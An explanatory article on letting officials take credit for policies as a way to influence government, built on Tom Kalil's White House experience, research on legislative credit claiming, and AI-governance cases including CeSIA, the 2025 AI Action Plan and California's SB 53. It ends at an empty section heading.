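# Giving decision-makers the credit as a way to influence government policy

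## What Tom Kalil's advice says and where it comes from

Giving decision-makers the credit is a way of influencing government in which the person who develops or promotes a policy lets someone else be seen as responsible for it. The credit often goes to a principal, the official whom a staffer or adviser serves and who has the authority to decide, such as a president, minister, agency head or legislator. It can also go to an agency or an outside ally whose work the policy needs. The usual reasoning is that officials try harder for an idea when they benefit from it, and that being seen as responsible for a good policy benefits them. Advisers and lobbyists pass this advice on from experience, and most of the evidence for it is their accounts of their own careers. This is also true of the evidence from Tom Kalil, one of the best-known sources of the advice, who worked in the White House for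 16 years under Presidents Bill Clinton and Barack Obama.

### An office that cannot give orders

Kalil's advice came out of a policy job in the Executive Office of the President, the president's own staff. This staff is much smaller than the departments and agencies, such as the Department of Education or NASA, which hold most of the US government's money, staff and legal powers. In *White House Policy Wonks*, a paper for the research organisation MITRE, Blackburn advised new administrations not to fill these policy jobs with campaign operatives. According to MITRE (2021), the job is to bring together people from all the agencies that an issue touches and guide them to a plan that those agencies are willing and able to carry out. Staffers have to accept that they cannot succeed alone.

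The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is one of these offices, and Blackburn spent eight years there as an assistant director. Its head serves as the president's science adviser. According to Statecraft's *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*, an interview with Kalil, the office has little formal authority and its power is mainly advisory.

In a long podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kalil explained that even a staffer with the president's ear has to do more than get a presidential order signed. He estimates that announcing a policy comes about a third of the way through the work. Late in an administration, an agency may have received more presidential orders than it can carry out, so it picks the ones that look most doable. Agencies'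 responses ranged from meaningful action to the least they thought they could get away with. The Department of Education, for instance, cared less about science and technology teaching than Obama did, and its response fell well short of his interest. Civil servants also stay on after political appointees leave, so a policy that they support only while someone is watching is unlikely to last.

Kalil volunteered for Michael Dukakis's campaign in 1987 and wrote position papers for Clinton's in 1992. He then joined the new National Economic Council, the White House body that coordinates economic policy, while in his twenties. He spent the George W. Bush years at the University of California, Berkeley, and worked at OSTP from 2009 to 2017, later as deputy director for technology and innovation. He has since worked in philanthropy, first at Schmidt Futures and now as chief executive of Renaissance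 Philanthropy.

Kalil calls the central skill of these jobs "influence without authority", which means getting people to act when they do not report to you and you control no budget. He told Wiblin and Harris that in the Clinton years he had a desk, a phone, a computer and a White House business card, and almost everyone he needed to persuade worked for somebody else. He saw an advantage in this, because an official with a budget and a defined responsibility gets strange looks for having opinions about other people's programmes, whereas he could take an interest in nearly anything. One of his recruits, Maya Shankar, also started with no budget. She arrived in her late twenties, recruited 20 behavioural scientists into government, got them to start 60 collaborations with agencies, and persuaded Obama to sign an executive order that put the team on a permanent footing.

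Kalil calls people who work like this policy entrepreneurs. They find or develop policy ideas and build the support needed to get them adopted and carried out. In the opening of his 2017 article on the subject, which The Living Library reproduces, Kalil writes of "generating or spotting new ideas", and much of his own work was spotting. For example, a group of scientists and engineers brought him the idea for the BRAIN Initiative, a federal neuroscience programme. Someone who makes a career of promoting other people's ideas has already given up the credit for thinking of them.

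### The rule

Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, told Kalil that the OSTP team was famous for a "no credit ethos" and asked whether it had arisen just because of the people there. Kalil said it was an active effort. The team was not "allergic" to credit, he said, but when claiming credit conflicted with getting something done, they should "always choose getting something done". If someone else really cared about the credit, the team let them have it.

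In Kalil's example, an agency would sometimes badly want its own person to introduce the president at a White House event. Kalil thought the agency should have the role if the symbolism mattered to it and having the role made it keener on the idea. The trade probably appealed to an office like OSTP, which had little money to offer agencies but could give up a speaking slot without losing much.

Asked whether this mattered more in politics, Kalil said it was probably useful anywhere, but he thought it particularly useful to care less about credit than the people in politics who do care about it. The same habit applied within the team, which Doug Rand, one of its members, called a team of dolphins, not sharks. Members were not supposed to compete with each other for credit.

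This rule is narrower than general advice to be modest. It applies when credit and results conflict, usually because someone else wants the credit and has something to contribute. If nobody else wants the credit and claiming it would do no harm, the rule gives no reason to hold back. Kalil recalled it as a rule of thumb after leaving government. He named no agency that worked harder because its head got to introduce the president, and no policy that failed because someone at OSTP insisted on recognition. He was well placed to notice such effects, but he may also be more likely to remember the times when the rule worked.

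### What the 2017 article adds

*Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House* (Kalil, 2017), published two years before the interview, sets out twelve maxims for getting things done in large organisations. None has credit as its heading, which can be checked against the list that the Helen Brown Group, a fundraising research firm, drew up for its own profession. A reader's summary on a University of Bristol blog highlights "influence without authority as a job description" and doesn't mention credit either. The interview is therefore the source to rely on for Kalil's views on credit, and credit looks like a fairly small part of the method he teaches.

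Some of the maxims do bear on giving decision-makers the credit. The third is that if you want someone to help you, you should make it as easy as possible. When Kalil wanted John Holdren, then head of OSTP, to persuade a cabinet secretary of an idea, he asked whether Holdren would send an email if Kalil drafted it. Kalil told Statecraft that Holdren would look over the draft and perhaps add a line about the last time he and the secretary had dinner. Kalil did the same for agencies. If an agency had nobody to work on an initiative and no budget to hire anyone, his team would ask whether it could find a desk and a phone for someone who came free of charge. In both cases the helper does less of the work and still appears as the one who acted.

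The seventh maxim is to find and recruit allies. According to the Helen Brown Group account, these include people who are eager to make an impression or further their careers. Such allies probably value public recognition the most, and recognition is one of the few things a staffer without a budget can arrange. Kalil does not draw this connection, at least in that list.

The whiteboard advice from Kalil's office to "talk to who owns the paper" also applies here. When people asked how he had got the president to say something in the State of the Union address, the answer was that he had talked to the speechwriter. Only people inside the White House knew of Kalil's part in the president's words.

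In the email and the speech, the credit goes to the boss, which is ordinary staff work. In the example of the introduction, it goes to an agency, because the policy could not happen without the agency's effort. The head of an agency is not an OSTP staffer's boss and may well be a rival for the president's attention. So Kalil's advice covers anyone whose cooperation the policy needs, whether they rank above, beside or below the person giving the credit.

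### Older versions of the idea

The idea is much older than Kalil's advice. Ronald Reagan had a sign on his Oval Office desk saying that there is no limit to what a man can do if he doesn't mind who gets the credit. He described it in a February 1988 speech, according to the Reagan Foundation. People often attribute a similar line to Harry Truman, apparently by mistake. WIST (2004), a quotations website, found no evidence for the attribution from Truman's lifetime, and the earliest example it lists is from *Time* magazine in November 1988, 16 years after his death. A search of Truman's words for RealClearPublicAffairs (2020) also found nothing.

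Garson O'Toole, who investigates the origins of quotations, posted a history of the saying to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In *Quote*, O'Toole (2010) dates the earliest version found to 21 September 1863, when the politician Mountstuart Grant Duff recorded in his diary a remark by an English Jesuit, Father Strickland. Strickland said he had observed throughout his life that people can do "an immense deal of good" if they don't mind who gets the credit. When the diary was published in 1897, a reviewer repeated the remark and added, "Members of Parliament, please copy." Later writers attributed the saying to the American clergyman Edward Everett Hale or the Oxford scholar Benjamin Jowett, or named no source.

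A saying can last 160 years because people like it, but O'Toole's collection also includes a brief example of someone using the method. In 1905, John Ruskin's editors quoted letters in which the critic described how he managed other people's opinions. Everybody sent him their views privately, and he picked out what he wanted, presented it as Mr So-and-so's, and praised it heavily. That is quite close to Kalil's practice, except that Ruskin also chose which of So-and-so's views would count.

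The White House has its own tradition, which arose from a different worry. By 1936 the New Deal had created more agencies than Franklin Roosevelt could oversee, so he appointed a committee under Louis Brownlow to propose a remedy. The Brownlow Committee's *Report of the President's Committee on Administrative Management* (1937) recommended a few new presidential aides, probably no more than six, with great physical vigour and "a passion for anonymity". They were to "remain in the background, issue no orders, make no decisions, emit no public statements". An official summary, *Summary of the Report of the Committee on Administrative Management* (Roosevelt, 1937), likewise described them as working "directly and anonymously". Congress rejected the 1937 reorganisation bill but passed a weaker one in 1939, which led to the creation of the Executive Office of the President, where OSTP now sits.

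The Brownlow Committee wanted to stop aides from becoming "assistant presidents" who would stand between the president and department heads and use power on their own account. It was not trying to make agencies enthusiastic. The aides had no need to speak in public, since the president already had secretaries to deal with Congress and the press. Their work was to collect information for the president's decisions and then make sure the departments promptly heard about them. Kalil's staff went well beyond this role by launching initiatives and building coalitions for them.

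### Credit, anonymity and concealment

The Brownlow aides and Kalil's team both avoided publicity. People who quote the old saying tend to conflate several kinds of conduct.

Giving credit away means letting someone else appear responsible for something you helped bring about. The people involved can all still know about your role. For example, the agency head who introduces the president knows which White House office pushed the policy, and so do the officials in the room. Kalil was content for the public not to know his name as long as a small circle did.

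Staying anonymous means keeping your name out of public view, and it need not benefit anyone else's reputation. A Brownlow aide who quietly gathers facts for the president gives the president no credit, because the decision was the president's all along. A well-known adviser can also give away credit without being anonymous, by publicly praising a minister for a reform.

Concealing one's role goes further than declining the credit, because it requires other people to believe something false. O'Toole's collection has an example of this too, from a 1909 memoir by Edward Cook, one of Ruskin's editors. Cook describes a journalist who supplies a statesman with arguments and happy phrases and then, with a straight face, applauds them as if they were new to him. Cook approved, and cited the old saying in support. But anyone who takes the applause for an independent judgement has been misled about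 where the arguments came from.

Kalil advises people to give decision-makers the credit, but his later conduct suggests that he does not want them to keep their own role secret for good. In the interview he talked freely about what he had done in government, from the National Nanotechnology Initiative to the law that lets every agency offer prizes for inventions. Statecraft itself was founded on his idea of interviewing officials as they leave government, when they are free to explain how they got things done. *Policy Entrepreneurship*, a guide from his current organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, names the people behind particular reforms, including Jennifer Erickson, a former member of his OSTP team who campaigned to overhaul the American organ transplant system. The official gets the credit while the policy still needs the official's help, and the fuller story can be told afterwards.

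## Why giving away credit can get a policy adopted

The case for Kalil's rule depends on how officials behave. They have little time and many requests. Adopting an idea takes effort and carries some risk, and public credit rewards them for both. Officials who see an idea as their own defend it, make sure somebody carries it out, and trust the adviser with the next problem. Political scientists have studied several steps in this argument, mostly in the US Congress. Their best-known work helps show which steps are well supported, but it does not test the advice by comparing advisers who gave the credit away with similar advisers who kept it.

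### Helping an official who has no time

Kalil told Wiblin and Harris that when he worked in the White House, visitors often said their issue was important. He would agree and ask what they wanted him to do. They would say he should make it a priority, but when he asked what that would look like, they could not tell him. Policymakers already have more problems than they can handle, so they rarely welcome another one without a solution.

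Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, built a model around this shortage of time to explain why lobbyists concentrate on legislators who already agree with them. That pattern makes little sense if lobbying is mainly a way of buying votes or changing minds. In the model, a legislator divides limited resources, including staff time and expertise, between one issue and their other goals, so more progress on that issue means less on the rest. A lobbyist who specialises in the issue adds to these resources with policy analysis, draft speeches and news of where colleagues stand. The legislator's goals stay the same, but they can now do more on this issue.

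A lobbyist's help is more likely to draw a legislator's effort to an issue if the legislator must work on that issue to benefit. If a lobbyist writes a speech that the legislator had already decided to give, the legislator saves time and may use most of it on other issues. If the lobbyist suggests an amendment instead, the legislator has to assign a staffer to it to get any benefit, which delays lower-priority work. Hall and Deardorff compare this second kind of help to a matching grant, where recipients must put in some of their own money, and they think most lobbying works this way. Credit for a particular policy may have a similar effect, because the official can earn it only by working on that policy.

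In this model, however, an official who already wants a policy may adopt it simply because someone else has done the work, whoever gets the credit. Kalil offered help and credit together when he drafted an email for Holdren to send, so it is hard to tell from his experience how much each mattered. Credit probably matters more to a lukewarm official, for whom the policy alone is not enough of a reward. Hall and Deardorff agree that trading favours or persuading makes more sense with uncommitted legislators, but they expect lobbyists to do this mainly before close public votes.

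### What the credit is worth to the official

In *Congress* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew defined credit claiming as acting to make others believe that you are "personally responsible for causing the government" to do something they want. Mayhew argued that members of Congress do this because people will want to keep a member in office if they think that member can get them what they want. Members therefore spend much of their time looking for things to take credit for.

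Officials can claim credit more believably for some things than for others. Voters may believe a member of Congress who takes credit for a local dam, even if the member had nothing to do with it, because members are supposed to be able to get dams built. Hardly anyone will believe a member who claims to have curbed inflation, because many other members probably supported the same bill and voters can't easily check who did what. This suggests that advisers should offer officials something specific that they could plausibly have done. If the adviser stays quiet, the official also has one less competitor for the credit.

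Voters do seem to respond to these claims when they see them. In experiments reported in *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (Grimmer, Messing and Westwood, 2012), people read messages in which legislators claimed credit for spending, then gave their opinions of the legislators. How often a legislator claimed credit affected these opinions more than how much money the legislator claimed to have brought in. The paper also compared senators' press releases with a 2006 survey of voters. Senators who claimed credit more often for spending in their state had somewhat higher approval, but the result was only marginally significant.

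Simas, Kistner and colleagues (2025) studied the question again with much more data in *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness*. In one of their experiments, 1,380 people saw mock social media posts from invented legislators. Some posts only took a position, such as that local transport needed investment, while others claimed credit for a bill or for a sum of money. On a scale from 0 to 1, Democrats' average satisfaction with Democratic legislators was 0.67 after a post that only took a position and 0.72 after one that claimed credit for funding. Among Republicans, the averages for the same legislators were 0.48 and 0.55. Claims by Republican legislators made no clear difference. Nearly 60% of the people who saw a credit claim thought the legislator probably or definitely meant it.

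Outside the experiments, the benefit mostly disappeared. Simas and colleagues examined newsletters, tweets and Facebook posts by members of Congress from 2009 to 2022. Members who got more done claimed more credit, but overall, members who claimed more credit were no more popular with their constituents. Those who claimed more credit for policy work, as opposed to local funding, were slightly more popular among independents and supporters of the other party. Claiming credit probably had little effect because few people see the claims. In 2021 and 2022, the average Facebook post by a House member got about 892 views, compared with 229 for posts claiming credit for policy work and 112 for those claiming credit for funding.

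This weakens the simplest version of the argument, that officials want credit because it wins them votes. But Simas and colleagues point out that members may be addressing donors, interest groups, journalists or other politicians, who pay closer attention and can check a claim. In Mayhew's example from the 1960s, postal unions closely watched the House and Senate committees that dealt with their pay, and supplied money and volunteers to members who helped them. The agency heads in Kalil's stories did not face voters. When one of them wanted to introduce the president at an event, the audience that mattered was probably the president and the other people in the room.

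Officials may also want credit whether or not it does them much good. Mayhew thought it extraordinarily hard to say how much local benefits affect elections, but doubted that any member of Congress felt able to wait for precise information. It is enough for the adviser that the official believes the credit is valuable.

### Ownership and trust

There is less evidence that officials work harder for an idea once it is publicly theirs. Mayhew observed that most members of Congress are safest sticking to the positions they have already taken. If the same is true of other officials, someone who has announced a policy will find it awkward to abandon.

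But an official who doesn't abandon a policy may still do little for it. Officials get most of the credit when a policy is announced, before most of the work is done, so one who cares only about credit could then turn to other things. It would make sense for the adviser to save some of the credit, perhaps with a second presidential event, until the agency has results.

Kalil describes how he earned his colleagues' trust as an adviser. In 1993 he was one of the few people in the White House in touch with computer network researchers. At DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, he saw an early web browser running on a connection at least a hundred times faster than a dial-up modem. He explained to his White House colleagues, most of whom had not heard of the internet, why this would matter. When he later argued for a big investment in nanotechnology, they were willing to give him the benefit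 of the doubt.

His colleagues trusted him because he had been right and they knew he was the one who had told them. An adviser whose part in a success is unknown even to insiders doesn't gain this kind of reputation.

### An example with invented numbers

Whether to give the credit away depends on how much this improves the policy's chances and how much the adviser values the credit. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Let V be what the policy's adoption is worth to the adviser, and c what public credit for it is worth, including anything the credit would later bring in, such as funding. The policy has probability p0 of adoption if the adviser keeps the credit and p1 if the adviser gives it away. The credit is worth something only if the policy passes, so giving it away is better when

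p1·V > p0·(V + c).

Suppose V = 100, p0 = 0.2 and p1 = 0.3. Giving the credit away is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. Keeping it is worth 0.2 × (100 + c), which is less than 30 if c is below 50. So in this example, the adviser should give the credit away if they value it less than half as much as the policy.

Insiders may still know who did the work. If their recognition is worth r = 10 when the policy passes, giving away the public credit has an expected value of 0.3 × 110 = 33, and the limit on c rises to 65.

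The limit depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, so the same increase in probability raises the limit more when adoption is unlikely. If giving away the credit raised the chance of adoption from 0.6 to 0.7, the limit would be only about 17, leaving aside recognition from insiders.

An adopted policy may still not be carried out. Suppose the public credit comes when the policy is adopted, but it then has only a 0.5 chance of being carried out and is worthless if it isn't. With the original probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the limit falls from 50 to 25. If an official who owns the policy raises the chance of carrying it out to 0.6, the limit rises to 40. The answer can therefore depend heavily on whether ownership makes officials follow through, a claim that has rather thin support.

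Advisers have to guess these probabilities because, for any one policy, they see only what happened after they gave the credit away or after they kept it.

### The BRAIN Initiative

The BRAIN Initiative goes back to a meeting that four foundations held for about 25 neuroscientists and nanoscientists at Chicheley Hall, England, in late summer 2011. In the last session, the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste proposed developing technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a neural circuit, as he recalls in *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative* (Yuste, 2017).

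The scientists worked on the proposal, which they called the Brain Activity Map, over almost a dozen more meetings. It reached Kalil in late 2011 and 2012. Before promoting it, he asked other researchers whether the technology was far enough along and how much it would matter if the project succeeded. Neuroscientists thought a lack of tools was holding their field back. They could measure a few neurons precisely or take a fuzzy picture of the whole brain, but could do nothing in between.

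In October 2012 Kalil attended the Society for Neuroscience's meeting in New Orleans with Miyoung Chun, the Kavli Foundation's vice-president for science programmes. Kalil's father, a neuroscientist, was surprised to see him there, according to Nature's *Behind the scenes of a brain-mapping moon shot*. President Obama announced the initiative in April 2013, with money from the National Institutes of Health, DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

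Obama launched the initiative publicly, but the people behind the idea got credit too. The Kavli Foundation's statement on the launch described the 2011 meeting and the importance of the scientists' proposal. According to *Report on NSF Kavli BRAIN Mtg 1* (2013), the initiative grew out of the Brain Activity Map. In UC San Diego's *Mapping the Mind*, a scientist at the university's Kavli Institute for Brain and Mind said that the foundation and the institute had played important roles in sparking it. Yuste later told the story in the journal *Cell*, and *Nature* reported Kalil's part. The scientists probably lost little credit among their peers by letting the president take credit with the public.

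The idea changed as it became White House policy. The Brain Activity Map was a plan to map the activity of all the brain's neurons, whereas the official goal was to give scientists tools for getting "a dynamic picture of the brain". Kalil says the government deliberately avoided committing to a single method. People who let an official own their idea may have to accept changes like this.

The case fits the mechanism but is weak evidence for it. It isn't obvious that anyone gave up much credit, since neither a scientist nor a White House staffer could have launched a federal programme in their own name. The president's involvement also created a deadline. Kalil used the BRAIN Initiative to explain a saying in his office, "the schedule is your friend". His point was that once the president has an event on the initiative in two weeks, staff can tell people to finish their part because it is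 for the president. Agencies may have worked hard because of the deadline, regardless of who would get the credit.

### Where the mechanism fails

Some policies bring an official more blame than credit. Hall and Deardorff imagine a legislator who strongly opposes tighter pollution controls and then learns that many parents of children with asthma are paying attention. They expect the legislator to still oppose the controls but do less to fight them, so that any harm is harder to trace back to the legislator. An official who expects blame will not want to be the public face of a policy. An adviser may help more by spreading the responsibility, for example by getting an outside panel to recommend the policy first.

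Officials can also be blamed for taking credit they did little to earn. Simas and colleagues mention that President Biden publicly criticised Republican members of Congress for claiming credit for spending they had voted against.

Two officials may each want to be the only one who gets the credit, and only one person can introduce the president. Sometimes an adviser can divide the policy so that each official has a separate part to announce. In a column for the Federation of American Scientists, Kalil asks people to imagine a magic laptop that makes any plausible press release come true, and to write down which organisations are agreeing to do what. He uses the exercise to plan coalitions, but a real press release like this would also give each partner something of its own to claim. Dividing the policy won't help much if an official's real aim is to keep a rival out.

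Other officials do not care about credit. In the worked example, p1 would then equal p0, so an adviser would gain nothing by giving up credit. Such an official may want the policy for its own sake, or may like the idea but have nobody to work on it. In either case, a finished draft or an extra member of staff would help more.

Credit can hurt a policy later, when a successor drops it because it belongs to a rival. Kalil suggests imagining that everyone in the current administration leaves, and asking what happens the next day. He told Wiblin and Harris that the first Trump administration had ordered agencies to reverse Obama's policies on climate and the environment. But the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which began under Clinton, was still running under its fourth president. The civil servants involved thought it was a good idea, and Kalil expected them to continue unless someone told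 them to stop. Climate policy was also far more divisive than nanotechnology, so civil servants' support may not explain the whole difference.

Legislation protects a policy better than an executive order or a regulation does. A new president can revoke an order, and an agency can replace a regulation, but repealing a law takes an act of Congress. Kalil believes this is why the power to offer prizes for inventions has lasted. DARPA got it while he worked for Clinton, Congress later extended it to every agency, and by 2019 agencies had used it more than 800 times. An adviser who wants a policy to outlast the official who announced it therefore has more people to credit, including the civil servants who will run it and legislators from both parties.

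## How people in AI governance put it into practice

People who work on AI policy are often in the position Kalil was in, with ideas about what the government should do but no authority to do it. A French non-profit, a White House adviser and the advocates behind a California law dealt with this in different ways. Most of the evidence about the non-profit and the adviser comes from the people who did the work. California publishes more of its records, so it is easier in that case to compare who took the credit with who helped.

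### Private advice to ministries

In June 2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie described how the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which he co-founded, advises governments on the risks of advanced AI. He distinguishes outsider work, done through the press, public statements and campaigns, from insider work, done through private advice to officials or from a post inside government. CeSIA does both, but Segerie estimates that the public doesn't see about 70% of its work. This part consists of private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker.

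Segerie came to policy from technical research, and at first he used what he calls the "bazooka" approach to meetings, delivering prepared talking points without finding out much about what the official needs. People who think time is short and that they may not get a second meeting are especially likely to do this. Segerie thinks it can work in a parliament, where there are hundreds of members to approach. In the executive branch, perhaps three or four people matter and they all know one another, so one bad meeting can do lasting damage. In France, he would rather brief those few advisers than the whole parliament. The campaign group ControlAI, by contrast, has briefed British lawmakers in large numbers.

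Segerie now prefers to start as a "useful assistant". He finds out what the official is working on that month, sends a short note on a question that puzzles them, or introduces them to someone they should know. The topic may have little to do with his own main concerns. Weeks or months later, the official calls him with a question closer to those concerns. By then he has become a trusted adviser and can speak more openly. He adds that an adviser must still explain their own view of the risks at some point.

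CeSIA's memos often tell an official what they can say, or which measure they can support, without political risk. It is usually safe because another official document already frames the issue the same way. Segerie uses CeSIA's opinion poll for the same purpose. In that poll, French people supported "red lines" for AI (limits that nobody may cross) by about nine to one.

These memos offer officials protection from blame more than credit, which probably suits the people who receive them. A minister's adviser gets little public credit for a policy, but has to persuade the minister that it is safe to support. A memo that makes this case saves the adviser work and lets them present the argument as their own.

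Segerie's most specific example is the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort by the G7 countries to agree on how companies should develop advanced AI. Its reporting framework, which the OECD runs, is a list of questions for AI companies to answer publicly. Segerie says that CeSIA worked on the questions, made sure they covered whistleblower protection, and got a question included about the threshold at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless the company reduces it. Officials could accept these small requests without taking a new position on AI.

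Anyone can check whether the published framework contains these questions, but it is much harder to check whether they would be there without CeSIA. This is a problem of attribution, which means working out who or what caused a policy outcome, regardless of who gets public credit. Segerie admits that he often doesn't know who was behind the main achievements in AI governance, and readers of his account have disputed how much CeSIA contributed. One of his main measures of success is how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations, but an official who has made an idea their own may have no reason to cite anyone. If CeSIA later published its memos, readers could at least compare their wording and dates with the official texts.

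### Holding the pen at the White House

In January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for an AI Action Plan within 180 days. OSTP led the writing. Dean Ball, who wrote about AI policy before joining OSTP as a senior adviser, was the plan's organising author. He left the government soon after its launch. He described the work in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, and in an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional.

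Ball's influence came largely from holding the pen, or controlling the text of a government document while others comment on it. Agencies' comments on a draft often conflict, and Ball told Statecraft that whoever holds the pen decides between them. This makes the role important even in an office with little formal power.

Ball also at first sent each agency only the objectives that concerned it, with all the recommended actions under each one. White House offices received the whole plan about a month before it came out. Agencies received it at the last minute, and even then Ball asked them to approve only their own parts. He compares this to running 20 or perhaps 40 small reviews at the same time. Dividing the plan this way reduced the risk of leaks and kept officials from commenting on parts that didn't concern them. Ball also used AI to simulate agencies' objections so that he could prepare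 for them.

By late April the draft was about 75% similar to the final version. Ball spent much of the next two and a half months working with agencies, often in person, sometimes on the wording and sometimes on winning over their leaders. In Hyperdimensional he recommends settling the main points privately before a formal meeting, so that the meeting is a "coronation". He writes that his own first meeting with the agencies was a disaster until a West Wing colleague, whom he thanks warmly but doesn't name, saved it.

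Ball had expected to need a promotion to special assistant to the president, but he found that nobody cared about titles at that level. People wanted someone in the room who would say something helpful, and many officials did not yet have settled ways of thinking about AI. Ball says the White House chief of staff can look only about ten days ahead, so anyone who can give good advice immediately is valuable. Former staffers had advised him to befriend his counterparts at the National Security Council, which coordinates foreign and defence policy, and to take on some of their work. He says this served him well in his first month or so.

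Ball writes that White House staffers get their power either from being useful or from the backing of senior officials, ideally the president. He was useful, and he also had the president's backing because Trump had personally ordered the plan. In late May, a reorganisation of the National Security Council gave him much of the council's AI work by default. Without a presidential order, he would probably have found it much harder to settle a dispute between two departments by editing a document.

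The administration presented the plan as its own. The president, the vice-president and five cabinet secretaries spoke at the launch on 23 July 2025, while Ball sat in the front row. The next day the White House published a press release titled *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). OSTP head Michael Kratsios, presidential AI and cryptocurrency adviser David Sacks and national security adviser Marco Rubio signed the plan's introduction. Good Morning America reported that Sacks and OSTP had developed the plan.

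Like the people behind the BRAIN Initiative, Ball probably gave up little by this. He writes that people treat anything a White House staffer says or does as coming from "The White House". He got his share of the credit later, from people who follow AI policy. His essay says that he did the drafting from blank page to finished product, but was far from the sole author. He gives no advice about credit, but like Kalil, he described his part in public only after he had left.

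The launch seems to have helped the plan. Ball says that in his last two or three weeks, many more people asked for OSTP's views and told him they were excited about carrying out the plan. Some agencies cited the plan to justify things that were not directly in it. Ball attributes this partly to the launch and partly to the plan's reception, which was better than he had expected. He also agreed with his interviewer that it matters when principals stand up and say something.

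This fits Kalil's rule, but as with the BRAIN Initiative, agencies may simply have responded to the president's involvement. The five secretaries on stage shared in the credit, but Ball does not say whether their departments then did more than others. If an agency is holding something up, Ball advises trying to resolve the problem with the agency first, then calling the chief of staff if that fails.

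Outsiders can read the executive order and the plan, but they must rely mostly on Ball's account of what happened in between. More evidence may emerge through Freedom of Information Act requests, which can cover OSTP staff's official messages because OSTP legally counts as an agency. The government may still withhold some records of internal deliberations.

### A California law and its sponsors

In California, the legislator who carries a bill is called its author. An outside group that writes a bill and finds a legislator to carry it can be listed as its sponsor. According to the California Globe, only the legislator's name appears on the bill, and the sponsors' names appear in the analyses that legislative committees publish. So the legislator gets more prominent credit, but anyone can look up the sponsors.

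Legislators commonly introduce bills sponsored by outside groups. In *Groups as Lawmakers*, Kroeger (2022) examined California bills from 1993 to 2014 and found that 40% of those introduced listed an outside sponsor, compared with over 60% of those that became law. Sponsored bills were also more likely to pass than otherwise similar bills. This may be because groups choose ideas that already have good prospects, rather than because sponsorship helps. But legislators clearly do take up other people's bills even when the sponsorship is public.

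The lists of sponsors may be incomplete, because some legislators evidently prefer to keep a group's role quiet when naming it would be embarrassing. In 2010 the *San Jose Mercury News* ran a series of critical stories about sponsored bills. A legislator's chief of staff later told KQED, a public broadcaster, that people at the Capitol had learned from the series to identify fewer bills as sponsored.

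The sponsors of SB 53, the 2025 California law on the most advanced AI models, were public from early on. State Senator Scott Wiener authored the bill. In April 2025, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed three advocacy groups as sponsors: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Wiener introduced witnesses from two of them as sponsors at a later hearing, according to a transcript published by CalMatters. After the legislature passed the bill, his office named all three groups in the last line of a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

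The bill followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a more demanding bill by Wiener that would have required safety testing and made developers liable for some harms. Encode and Economic Security California Action had sponsored that bill too, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend what the state should do.

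The April version of SB 53 dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, Wiener added transparency rules for the largest AI companies, drawing on the experts' report (Encode AI, 2025). Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). One late change cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California State Assembly).

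Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. In its announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025), the California Governor's Office credited Wiener as the author and said the law built on a report "called for by Governor Newsom". Wiener thanked the governor for convening the experts and working with him on the bill. The announcement did not name the sponsors.

Newsom is a better test of Kalil's rule than Wiener. Wiener had already fought for SB 1047, so nobody needed to offer him credit to interest him in AI safety. Newsom had vetoed that bill, but the new one was based on his own experts' report, so he could sign it as the next step in his own policy. He may, however, have signed it simply because it was milder. The new bill also had support from Anthropic, which it would regulate, and KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quoted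 a favourable statement from Meta.

The sponsors publicized their part. On the day of the signing, Economic Security California Action (2025), in *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53*, described a campaign of several years led by Wiener and the three groups, and thanked Wiener for his "tireless leadership". Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said the group was proud to have worked with Wiener and Newsom. Each group could tell its supporters it had helped win the law while publicly praising the politicians who passed and signed it.

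Wiener then used the law in his campaign for Congress. His campaign's page *AI That Benefits Everyone* called him the first American legislator to prove he could take on "Big Tech" and pass sweeping AI safeguards. The page does not mention the sponsors. A spokesperson told Gazetteer SF that "Scott wrote the landmark AI safety laws". In November 2026 he won the San Francisco seat of former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who had endorsed another Democrat. *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick* (Pho, 2026) said he had used the "cred" from the law to get to Congress. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* described him as having led the effort to pass the law.

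The law also seems to have brought him financial support. According to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026), which summarised an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, his campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a non-profit that favours AI regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Gazetteer SF gave a different account in a correction, saying that an Anthropic-funded political committee had given money to another committee that supported Wiener, and that his campaign had taken nothing directly from the company or its committee. Wiener said Public First supported him because he had been the first lawmaker in the country to introduce and pass AI regulation.

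So a legislator can take credit for a law even when the advocates are named too. The groups' names were in committee analyses and press releases, which lobbyists, journalists and funders read, but voters mostly heard about Wiener. The public documents do not show which provisions the sponsors drafted, so they neither confirm nor refute the spokesperson's claim that Wiener wrote the law.

Wiener has kept working on the issue. In December 2026, he said the new Congress should take "very strong action" on AI within its first 100 days (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wants to block AI systems from improving themselves until strong safeguards exist, and to cap the computing power that companies use for research and training. Advocates would hope for this from a legislator who has gained from their issue, but he might well have done the same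 without the reward, since he also kept working on it after the 2024 veto, when he had no law to take credit for.

### Advice for people starting out

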